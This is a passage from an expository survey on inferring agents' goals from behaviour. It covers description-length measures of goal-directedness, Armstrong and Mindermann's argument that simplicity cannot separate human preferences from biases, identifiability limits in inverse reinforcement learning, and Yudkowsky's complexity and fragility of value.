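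Changing the universal machine alters K(π′) and K(U) by at most the invariance constant. With the reversed divergence, the term for the prior also changes by at most a constant, because no environment's weight in the universal prior changes by more than a constant factor. The score g therefore shifts by at most a constant number of bits, whereas the same change can reverse the Legg-Hutter ranking of two agents. As with K, only values of g much larger than this shift are meaningful.

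Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and prior, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, where the outcomes are policies and the chance comes from random programs. A g of 20 means that roughly one random program in a million would do as well, not counting the bits for the goal and the prior.

Kosoy also conjectured that a high g determines the goal for practical purposes. If a policy has a high g for two different pairs of goal and prior, the conjecture implies that the best policy for one pair would do nearly as well as possible for the other. Someone could then help such an agent without knowing exactly which utility function describes its goal. Kosoy later wrote in the same discussion that the formal version was probably false, though another version might work.

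### The objection from as-if agency

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, doubt that behaviour can separate agents from other systems even in principle. They study when an observer can treat a system as if it were an agent, without assuming that some systems are "true" agents. The observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs, not just how it has behaved so far. The observer may attribute to the system any combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment for which the system's policy is optimal. The goal is to maximize the probability that some success occurs at least once.

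*Formalising the intentional stance 1* proves that a policy is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs if and only if it is deterministic. A policy that sometimes tosses a coin between two actions is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, those policies must do equally well, so the mixture cannot be the only optimal policy. For any deterministic policy, the observer can attribute the belief that the first deviation from it will make success permanently impossible. A stone, a thermostat and a chess program therefore all pass this test. Knowing how a system would behave in other circumstances does not help, because the attributed belief can cover those circumstances too. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contrasts this result with the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which starts with separate classes of agents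 and devices.

The framework also shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose an agent gains nothing from succeeding more than once, and its first action has a 90 per cent chance of success. If that action succeeds, action A would bring a second success. If it fails, action B would bring the first. The agent can't tell which has happened, so its best choice is B. An observer could say that the agent thinks A would probably work but doesn't care about repeating a success. The same choice also fits an agent that wants to succeed from now on and is certain that only B will work.

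The theorem does not refute measures based on description length, because it allows goals and beliefs of any complexity. The belief that every deviation is fatal has to specify the whole policy, so it saves no bits. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't identify better or more natural attributions, and they suspect that limits on an agent's abilities might provide a way to do so. The objection does show that optimality alone cannot distinguish agents. An observer also has to decide how heavily to penalise goals, beliefs and computation, and different penalties can lead to different conclusions.

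*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal mechanism. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. However, a measure can depend on an observer's choices and still be useful. People who use the same lists of goals and devices will calculate the same code lengths, just as people who use the same universal machine agree on the definition of K.

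### Measuring goal-directedness in trained systems

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal improves predictions of a system's choices. For each achievable level of success at the goal, they find the most random policy that reaches it. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's choices and compare its log loss with that of assigning every action equal probability.

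The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has a loss of 0.50 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because predicting the opposite of what would get the cheese works equally well. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system that cannot affect its supposed goal scores zero.

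A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable but scores zero for the goal of getting the cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. It would score 0.69 for the goal of going left. The choice of candidate goals therefore partly serves the purpose of the length penalty in other measures. The measure also compares the goal with random guessing, not with a simple device, so a thermostat can get a perfect score. It shows how many nats a goal saves, but not whether a simple rule would save just as many.

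*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a random reward function and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are about a million deterministic policies. If the second method produces a certain policy once in a thousand attempts, that policy's score is about 1,000, which corresponds to a description about 10 bits shorter. A policy that is optimal only for a rare, contrived reward has a low score.

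They trained classifiers to estimate such ratios in 10,000 small artificial environments. The most informative feature was whether a policy chose to stay in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often. They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B with the loss on either every token or only a few, as an analogy for frequent and rare rewards. A classifier could tell from a model's internal activations which way it had been trained, even on a second dataset. This shows that training leaves a detectable trace, but it is only indirect evidence about goals, because predicting fewer tokens is not obviously more goal-directed than predicting all of them.

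In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, which they asked to find its way through mazes. The model chose a best move 97.3 per cent of the time on grids 7 cells wide and 78.7 per cent on grids 15 cells wide. If there is only one best move at each step, knowing the goal reduces the code length of its moves from 2 bits each to about 0.2 on the small grids and 1.1 on the large ones. Rotating or reflecting the mazes made no significant difference.

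The model also responded to objects that merely looked like goals. It succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door, but when there was no door it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who described its behaviour only in terms of the stated goal would therefore miss a regularity, as Jones does in Dennett's example.

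A mistake can also be a sensible response to a false belief. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained a second, small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. It classified about 75 per cent of cells correctly before the model began its written reasoning and 60 per cent afterwards. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been the best moves in the reconstructed maze. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than the lack of a goal.

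Overall, however, the reconstructed maze was not a better guide to the model's moves. On grids 7 cells wide, 90.1 per cent of the moves were best for the reconstruction, compared with 97.3 per cent for the real maze. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the match above that for the real maze, but it also made it easier for a move to count as correct. In preliminary tests, replacing activations in a single layer at the positions used for the reconstruction did not change the model's behaviour. Replacements changed its moves only when they covered all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the maze or the token just before the answer. Arghal and colleagues have therefore not established that the model uses the map they reconstructed to choose its moves.

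## Whether the simplest explanation reveals what someone wants

Orseau and colleagues could tell which balloon the triangle in the maze wanted because they assumed in advance that an agent usually takes a best move and otherwise errs at random. People also make systematic mistakes, and nobody has a complete list of them. An observer who doesn't know how a person turns wishes into actions has to infer both the wishes and that process together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the observer can't rely on the shortest joint explanation being the right one.

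Their problem belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. Developers use it when they can't write down a suitable reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. It learned travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Most such methods assume that people choose well apart from random noise. That assumption seems to work for choosing roads, but it is doubtful for decisions that people regret.

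### Planners and rewards

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state, and a policy π picks one action in each state. A planner p is a rule, including any errors and biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. Together, p and R form a decomposition of π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the person's whole policy, and so what they would do in every possible state, which means that watching for longer cannot help.

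Suppose an office worker eats a biscuit when the biscuits are on the desk but abstains when they are in a cupboard down the hall. Many people would say that the worker wants to abstain but gives in to temptation. The table compares this explanation with three degenerate ones, which fit the behaviour but don't help explain it.

| Explanation | Rewards at the desk (eat, abstain) | Rewards at the cupboard (eat, abstain) | How the planner chooses |
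|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | lowest reward at the desk, highest at the cupboard |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | eats at the desk and abstains at the cupboard, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | lowest reward |

All four produce the same policy, but they imply different advice for someone who wants to help. If the worker is tempted, the helper should move the biscuits to the cupboard. If the worker is greedy, the worker's only goal is to do exactly what the policy does, so there is nothing to improve. If the worker is anti-greedy, every choice is the worst possible, and the helper should reverse them all. If the worker is indifferent, nothing the helper does matters.

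The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, so it would produce the same policy if any other reward function replaced the zeros. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

A helper who knows nothing about the planner can go badly wrong. A policy's regret is the total reward the best policy would earn minus the total this policy earns. Whatever policy the helper follows, under some reward function its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Let R be the reward function that allows the largest regret, M, which is the difference between the best and worst possible totals under R. If the helper's policy earns v under R, its regret is the best total minus v under R, and v minus the worst total under −R. These two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. For example, if one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, choosing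 the wrong one has a regret of 2. A helper who doesn't know which is which can toss a coin, but the expected regret is still 1.

The bound assumes that every reward function in the range remains possible, including the negative of each. It describes the worst case without giving its probability. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved it in 2017 for an agent that sees only a corrupted version of its reward. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) therefore recommended that the paper put less emphasis on the bound and more on its new argument about simplicity.

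### Step 1: the degenerate explanations are short

Occam's razor is the usual way to choose among explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it by comparing K(p,R), the joint complexity of the planner p and the reward function R. They argue in two steps that this doesn't solve the problem, and each step needs separate support.

Step 1 is that the degenerate pairs are almost as short as any decomposition of the policy can be. A program for any decomposition becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. A program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair if we add another short instruction, such as one that turns any policy into the contrived goal of following it. Suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long and each instruction takes 100 bits. Then no decomposition can be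 shorter than 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100.

This proof requires a language in which the instructions are short. As with Müller's rigged machine, someone could design a language that gives the right pair a two-bit name and every other pair an extremely long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, but they don't say how large the constant is, and a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that it could be large. In everyday programming languages, however, looping over the actions and picking the one with the highest number takes little code.

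Requiring the reward function to be much shorter than the policy excludes the greedy pair but not the indifferent one, because a reward function that is zero everywhere is about as short as one can be. Limiting the length of the planner excludes the indifferent pair but allows the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to have similar lengths excludes all three pairs. However, an observer could still use the indifferent planner in half the states and the greedy one in the rest, and there is no reason to expect the right pair to be shorter than this mixture.

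Counting computation doesn't help much either. The indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each action to find the rewards, but even with 1,000 actions this adds only about 10 bits to Levin's Kt.

A related result is that the right pair can be reversed to give another pair that produces the same policy and is at most a short instruction longer, even when it is absurd as an explanation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p does with its negative. Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice, so it produces the same policy as applying p to R. For the tempted worker, the reversed reward function gives 0 for eating and −1 for abstaining, and the reversed planner succeeds at the desk but fails at the cupboard. This describes someone who wants biscuits but is too lazy to fetch them,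 which is just as believable. For a whole human life, the reversed explanation would be absurd, because it would describe someone who spends decades working hard for everything they hate.

Under the universal prior, 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely, so adding even a short instruction can matter. But the reversed pair isn't always longer, because a program that minimizes a cost can be exactly as short as one that maximizes a reward. The two then have the same prior weight.

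### Step 2: is the right explanation longer?

The "right" pair is one that people would consider a reasonable account of someone's wishes and biases. Under step 1, this pair could still be among the shortest. Step 2 is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that it is not, which they support with mostly qualitative arguments.

One argument is that biases are complicated. In a well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. This influence of an irrelevant number on a judgment is called anchoring, and it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition determines the size of every such mistake, because one can compare what the person does with the best policy for their reward function. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, because the first two imply no mistakes and the third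 implies the largest possible mistake every time.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In studies of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition therefore reflects the person who made it as well as the person it describes. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have long looked for a simple method of separating wishes from errors without finding one.

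*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* uses an auction to show where the extra information comes from. A bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark chocolate at €30. The announcer calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark chocolate "sour", and mentions the number 60 or 0 before each sale. Hearing 60 raises the bid by €10 and hearing 0 lowers it by €10, so the bidder offers €50 or €30 for milk chocolate and €40 or €20 for dark.

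The bidder may prefer milk chocolate. Or the bidder may prefer dark chocolate, but the word "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and the word "sour" subtracts €10, either through a bias or by changing how much the bidder enjoys the chocolate. The announced number could also act through a bias, or the bidder could enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard. Three explanations of the apparent preference and two of the announced number's effect make six combinations, all consistent with the same bids. If they are equally plausible, choosing the right one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain.

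The addition rule for complexity shows what Step 2 needs. Let B be a full account of a person's mistakes. The right pair determines both π and B, so up to a constant

K(p,R) ≥ K(π) + K(B | shortest program for π).

If the last term is 5,000 bits, the right pair is about 5,000 bits longer than the degenerate ones, and the universal prior makes it about 2^5,000 times less likely. The argument from biases assumes that the shortest program for the behaviour does not already separate wishes from mistakes. If it does, the last term is close to zero and the argument fails. Showing that the right pair is long is not enough to establish this assumption, because the behaviour also has a long description. A NeurIPS reviewer called an earlier formal version of the assumption strong and unjustified, but later found the explanation for it convincing.

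### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objects that the same argument would prevent anyone from discovering the laws of physics. Physicists explain a sequence of events E by applying laws to initial conditions. Short degenerate pairs of laws and initial conditions exist here too. The universe could start out empty, with a law that E then happens, or the initial conditions could contain all of E, with laws that do nothing. Most philosophers of science would not conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics. The objection accepts Step 1's construction but denies that it is enough without Step 2.

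Kokotajlo then proposes that the right pair may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If it is, the degenerate pairs must contain it plus an instruction that disguises it, so they are slightly longer. The right pair can also reveal more than the behaviour does without being more complex. The shortest program for any string shows how the string can be produced, which the string itself does not, yet the two have the same complexity up to a constant. Kokotajlo adds that physicists have not finished their search either, so the lack of a simple method for finding people's preferences proves little.

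Armstrong replies that preferences differ from physics. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything. The equivalent for a person would be knowing their whole policy, but we would still have to separate that policy into wishes and errors.

Armstrong also points out that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function makes the description barely any longer. This is true even if the right pair is the shortest, so the point doesn't depend on Step 2. Kokotajlo answers that one can insert a double negation into any theory, and that Occam's razor still works because the altered theory is slightly longer. Armstrong has the better case, because a double negation in a law of physics makes no difference to anyone who uses the law, whereas a helper who maximizes −R instead of R does the opposite of what the person wants. The reversed pair may also be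 no longer than the original.

In another reply, Armstrong defends Step 2 by arguing that the right pair contains the information that anchoring is a bias and that paying more for better chocolate is not. The pair must therefore be longer than the policy unless there is a simple way to extract this information from the policy, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo objects that this assumes the point in dispute. The failure to find a simple method is only weak evidence for Step 2, because no general method can find shortest programs and people have tried only a few candidates.

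Armstrong also suggests that the right pair seems simple to people because human brains automatically attribute beliefs and wishes to others. Like walking or recognizing a face, this ability may still be extremely difficult to program. The suggestion weakens an intuitive reason for doubting Step 2, but it isn't independent evidence that Step 2 is true.

Rohin Shah argues that predicting behavior doesn't require decomposing it into a planner and a reward function. The four explanations of the office worker predict the same behavior in every state, including states that never occur. Their predictions differ when the planner changes and the reward function stays the same. For example, a tempted worker who overcame the weakness for nearby biscuits would stop eating them, whereas a greedy worker has no weakness to overcome.

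Shah accepts that laws and initial conditions chosen only for simplicity and fit probably wouldn't reliably predict what would happen in other circumstances. If they did, Shah thinks it would be because physics really does follow simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. By contrast, Shah would be "astonished" if people had a reward function in their heads that drove all their behaviour. If no part of the brain corresponds to such a function, there is little reason to expect the shortest program for the behaviour to contain one. Shah also argues that many decompositions have about the same length, so it would be a coincidence if the right one were the shortest. Kokotajlo replies that a small difference in length is enough for Occam's razor to choose between them. Shah's doubt that brains contain a reward function matters more for Step 2, because it concerns how brains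 produce behaviour rather than how many alternatives someone can construct.

The exchange ended without agreement. Step 1 and the result about reversed signs hold in any language with short instructions for the constructions, but nobody has proved or refuted Step 2. Kokotajlo rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's argument but suspects that their conclusion is true, and does not believe that the right pair is the shortest. Kokotajlo thinks the simplest account of a brain will probably have many components, and that people will then have to debate which of them are wishes that a helper should respect and which are errors to correct.

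### Assumptions that could identify a reward

People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a good reason or a rational choice and do not follow from observations alone. One example is the assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This rules out the anti-greedy pair and usually supplies the one bit needed to choose between R and −R.

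Armstrong estimates that 2 bits are enough to rule out all three degenerate pairs. But other short and misleading pairs would take their place, such as one that describes the person as perfectly rational except for one trivial bias. An assumption that always identifies the right pair from the policy must contain at least K(p,R|π) bits, up to a constant, because otherwise it would give a description of the pair shorter than the shortest possible one. In the auction, choosing among the six known candidates takes 2.6 bits. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, a short instruction to find the shortest pair is enough. If describing the person's biases takes 5,000 bits beyond the policy, the assumptions have to supply about that many.

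Programmers might not have to write all of these bits themselves. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", teach an algorithm to interpret the psychological literature, which then supplies the rest. Without the labels, the literature is only more behaviour to explain. An algorithm that models people as perfectly rational can treat a psychology paper as something the author had a reason to write but did not necessarily believe. In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong guessed that perhaps the first 2 per cent of the work would be hard and the other 98 per cent easy.

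In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so much of the brain's machinery that a few examples aren't enough to tell them apart. Anchoring, for instance, may work more like a taste for certain numbers than like hindsight bias. The algorithm would then make large errors whenever it went beyond its labelled examples. The two scenarios differ in how many more bits the algorithm needs once it has the behaviour and the literature, and no one has measured that number.

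Looking inside a person's brain could also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting very confidently. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Alice calls, either because she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she is ahead, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and judges from his confidence that he is ahead. The two explanations have opposite reward functions. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it based its estimate on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the observer knows what the variables in the code represent, and observing a person's neurons does not by itself show what they represent.

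In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) obtain the missing information from tasks whose rewards are already known. They train a network on pairs of behaviour and reward to estimate the reward directly from behaviour, without a model of the planner. They prove that, with enough data, this method does as well as any inference from the behaviour can. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The guarantee requires people to behave the same way during training and use. It also requires someone to know the true rewards in the training data, which is realistic for a task like moving a block to a target but much harder for one like choosing a career.

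### What remains ambiguous when the planner is known

Even when the correct planner is known, more than one reward function may fit the observed behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes identification as a logical property of a model, where a quantity is identified if no two of its values would produce the same distribution of observable data. If a reward function is not identified, more data of the same kind will not determine it.

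Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how ambiguous the reward function remains under the standard planners. One of these is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often according to a fixed formula. Two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour if and only if they differ only in two specific ways.

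Potential shaping changes a reward function by giving a bonus for entering a state and taking it back when the person leaves. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A bonus of 9 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later cancel, because the later penalty counts as only 9. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit for a related model, in which behaviour determines the reward only up to such a potential. Researchers can add a rule that selects one reward function from each group of equivalent ones, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does, but the rule does not show which one the person has.

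The other change redistributes rewards among the possible results of an action without altering their average. For example, an action that leads to a coin toss could be worth 1 whichever way the coin lands, or 1,001 for heads and −999 for tails. Both average 1.

These ambiguities are harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because all the equivalent reward functions rank every policy in the same order, but they can be disastrous if it changes. If the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the first reward function still gives an average of 1, but the second gives 21. Given a choice between the toss and a certain reward of 5, someone with the first would take the 5 and someone with the second would take the toss. Similarly, if each step in the kitchen example counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the bonus and penalty no longer cancel, and a brief visit reduces the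 total reward by 0.9. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can make two previously equivalent reward functions differ as much as possible. The same is true of a tiny change in the discount rate, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that observing someone in several environments can reduce this ambiguity, but their solution depends on knowing the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

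The effects of a wrong planner depend on the kind of error. Skalse and Abate prove that a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the best policy if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other. The tempted office worker fails this condition at the desk, so the method would infer that the worker wants to eat biscuits there and would recommend leaving them where they are. A method that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors in the planner, and every standard method can go badly wrong if it assumes a slightly incorrect discount rate.

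An inferred reward function can fit the data well and still be wrong about what the person wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that one standard planner, which favours varied behaviour, can explain any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. The paper's method always produces a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own.

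Not knowing what an agent believes also makes it harder to infer what it wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its model of the world, including how its actions lead to rewards. Agents with different models can behave identically in familiar conditions but differently after a change, so an observer can sometimes only narrow down what an agent might do in new conditions. An office worker who believes the biscuit cupboard is locked would behave just like one who is trying to eat fewer biscuits, until someone left the cupboard door open.

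## How many bits human values need

In *Complexity of value* (2016), Yudkowsky argues that writing down what people want, instead of inferring it from their behaviour, would take a very long document. Suppose that programmers finish an AI that can learn nothing further about people, so its utility function must already contain everything it needs to know about good and bad outcomes. Under the complexity of value thesis, a utility function that leads to acceptable outcomes must contain a large amount of data, in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, and any goal that fits on a page of code would produce results that people would reject.

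Complexity of value is the claim that a good goal takes far more code to specify than a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. It goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an arbitrarily capable agent can pursue almost any goal. If orthogonality is true, good outcomes aren't automatic, but they could still be easy to arrange if a good goal took no more code than a paperclip goal.

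### What fragility adds

Fragility of value is the claim that losing a small part of a description of human values can ruin the whole result. Yudkowsky's example is a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. An AI with only 950 of those bytes might produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent, for instance if the missing bytes specify that someone must be conscious of the happy life. LessWrong's wiki page *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90 per cent like your friend.

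A description can be fragile without being complex. A ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits, but one wrong digit makes it useless. A photograph may take millions of bits and still be recognizable if one pixel in a hundred is wrong.

How fragile values are depends on how individual goods combine into total value. Suppose there are 20 goods, each with a score from 0 to 1, and an AI knows about only 19. It raises those to 1 and lets the last one fall to 0 to free resources for the others. The world then has 95 per cent of the maximum value if total value is the sum of the scores, but none if it is the product. Consciousness seems to multiply everything else, since a happy life that nobody experiences is worth nothing. A good reputation looks more like one term in a sum. LessWrong's example is novelty, without which people might relive a single best experience forever. Readers may disagree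 about how much value that would destroy.

### Why a short description might not exist

One premise of the thesis is that people want many things for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena listed life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and more than a dozen others. His list is only about 600 characters long, or roughly 600 bits for a reader who already knows English. The length of a full description of human values must therefore come mostly from the meanings of the words, because a program that can tell friendship from a convincing imitation would be much longer than the word "friendship".

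One could shorten the list of values by treating some as means to others. For example, freedom usually makes people happier, so perhaps they want it only for the sake of happiness. Yudkowsky answers that this works only if the agent pursuing happiness is weak. A powerful agent has better options than granting freedom, such as making an enormous number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness. Anyone who thinks this future lacks something must value more than happiness.

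Evolution gives a reason to expect such a list. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it gave them separate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and affection, rather than the single aim of having descendants. These drives work without reference to their original function. People who use contraception, for example, follow one of them and defeat its evolutionary purpose. An argument on LessWrong is that this leaves no reason to expect the drives to reduce to one another or to any single principle. This removes a reason to believe in a short generator inside the brain, but it does not prove that none exists.

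Yudkowsky also illustrates how short specifications fail. A user asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and it suggests filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After the user explains more, it suggests a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The user objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the user's answers contains facts the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

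A few failed attempts do not show that every short specification fails, so Yudkowsky adds a counting argument that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. (That figure is for a saving of 10 bits. Fewer than 1 string in 10^23 can be shortened by 10 bytes.) This applies to strings chosen at random, but human values came from a particular history. The digits of pi also show that a string can look random and still have a short program. If the limit L for the standard axioms is at most 100,000 bits, Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof that human values need, say, a million bits, so the thesis can only be a judgment about what is likely.

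### The case for simple values

Hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham hold that only pleasure is good in itself. They can explain the other items on Frankena's list as things that usually bring pleasure, and dismiss the discomfort about brains set to maximum happiness as a habit of thought formed in a world without such brains. They can take some encouragement from physics, where a few laws explain phenomena that once seemed unrelated.

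Defenders of the thesis reply that nobody built humans around an explicit goal. Very few of the goals that one could attribute to a brain are simple, and a brain full of accidental detail is unlikely to have one of them. The hedonist can answer that much of this detail doesn't count. A gambler's brain may respond strongly to slot machines, but few gamblers would include this among their values after thinking it over. LessWrong accepts that the morally relevant values could be a small and manageable subset of what people want. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that nobody can establish the thesis conclusively without first settling what makes something valuable. One possible answer is that people would endorse it after bringing their principles and judgments into agreement.

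A principle can also be short only because it leaves its main word undefined. In *Complexity based moral values*, a discussion of the idea that people value complexity, one participant considers a life spent breaking codes. A hash function, which scrambles data, is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so reversing one is difficult work on a simple object. The participants defined complexity differently, so they could disagree about whether such a life would be rich in it. The word "pleasure" has the same problem. A hedonist who counts the rewards of tiny learning algorithms as pleasure may have a short definition, but one who excludes them needs a longer one.

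Even if human values were simple, it would not be safe to program one formula into an AI and never revise it. A reader commenting on Arbital's copy of Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* argues that even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, people would still hesitate to commit irrevocably to any particular definition of diamond. Someone replying on the same page maintains that complexity matters for modest tasks too. If an AI that paints all the cars pink also needs to know not to fill the galaxies with pink cars, some of the difficulty arises long before anyone decides humanity's final destiny.

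### Simple rules with rich results

Simple rules can have varied results, so the variety of human life does not by itself show that human values are complex. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives Conway's Game of Life as an example. In this cellular automaton, a pattern of five cells called the R-pentomino changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into blocks, blinkers and other small pieces. The pattern after any number of steps still has a short description, consisting of the rule, the five cells and the number of steps. Similarly, the goal of winning at Go takes one line to state and leads to games that people study for years.

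A short calculation makes this precise. Let U be a utility function and S a finite set of possible outcomes. A program can go through S and print the first outcome with the highest utility, so

K(best outcome) ≤ K(U) + K(S) + constant.

If a goal and the set of options are both simple to describe, the best outcome may look intricate, but its complexity must be low. If the best outcome had a complexity of a billion bits, the goal or the set of options would have to be complex. However, the outcome that occurs may be one of many equally good ones, in which case some of its bits come from chance and carry no information about the goal.

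Complex values can also lead to simple outcomes. Someone with a long, irregular list of things to avoid might be satisfied with an empty room.

### How the answer depends on what is given

The number of bits needed to specify human values depends on what information the program can already use. For a rough comparison, let "values" be a program that judges any described outcome as people would. The relevant quantities are K(values), K(values | a human brain) and K(values | a model trained on human text).

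With unlimited computation, K(values) might be surprisingly small. Yudkowsky considers a machine with about 100 states that reruns entire evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one similar to humanity. With two symbols, such a machine takes only about 1,700 bits to specify. It is unclear how such a short program could recognize the right species, but nobody can rule it out. Yudkowsky excludes this case because it would require an unrealistic amount of computation and would create and destroy enormous numbers of minds, so the thesis is about practical specifications rather than K alone.

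Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, doesn't exclude it either. Even 10^120 steps would add only about 400 bits. Excluding it requires a strict limit on running time, as in the definition of epiplexity.

The genome gives another upper bound. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possibilities, so it holds about 6 billion bits. People also learn from experience, much of it through language. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 220 million words, or about 1.3 billion bits at six characters per word and 1 bit per character. The genome and this language together come to about 7.3 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. Most of this probably has nothing to do with values, since the genome also describes organs such as the liver.

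The senses supply far more data than the genome. If the eyes send 10 million bits per second for 16 hours a day, they send about 6 × 10^15 bits in 30 years. But people who have been blind from birth seem to want much the same things as everyone else, so most of these bits are unlikely to affect human values. The genome bound also leaves out a program that simulates how a body and brain develop, and an instruction for reading values from the finished brain.

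| What the program can use | Rough upper limit | What the limit assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with unlimited time | perhaps a few thousand bits | a short program can find humans among all evolved species |
| Nothing, but it contains a genome and a lifetime of language | 7.3 billion bits, plus a simulator and an instruction | genes and language determine the relevant values |
| Nothing, but it contains a 140-gigabyte language model | 1.1 trillion bits, plus a question | the model's judgments are accurate |
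| A human brain | the length of an instruction | someone can say how to read values from a brain |
| A language model | a few hundred bits, plus corrections | the model's errors are few or regular |

The bound for the language model is about 150 times the bound for the genome, but existing computers can run the model, while nobody can simulate a person's development.

For a brain, the limit depends on what counts as the person's values. If they are whatever the person would say when asked, the instruction "simulate the brain and ask it" is nearly enough. If they are the reward function in the right decomposition of the person's behaviour, the instruction also has to separate wishes from mistakes. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture, this could take thousands of bits.

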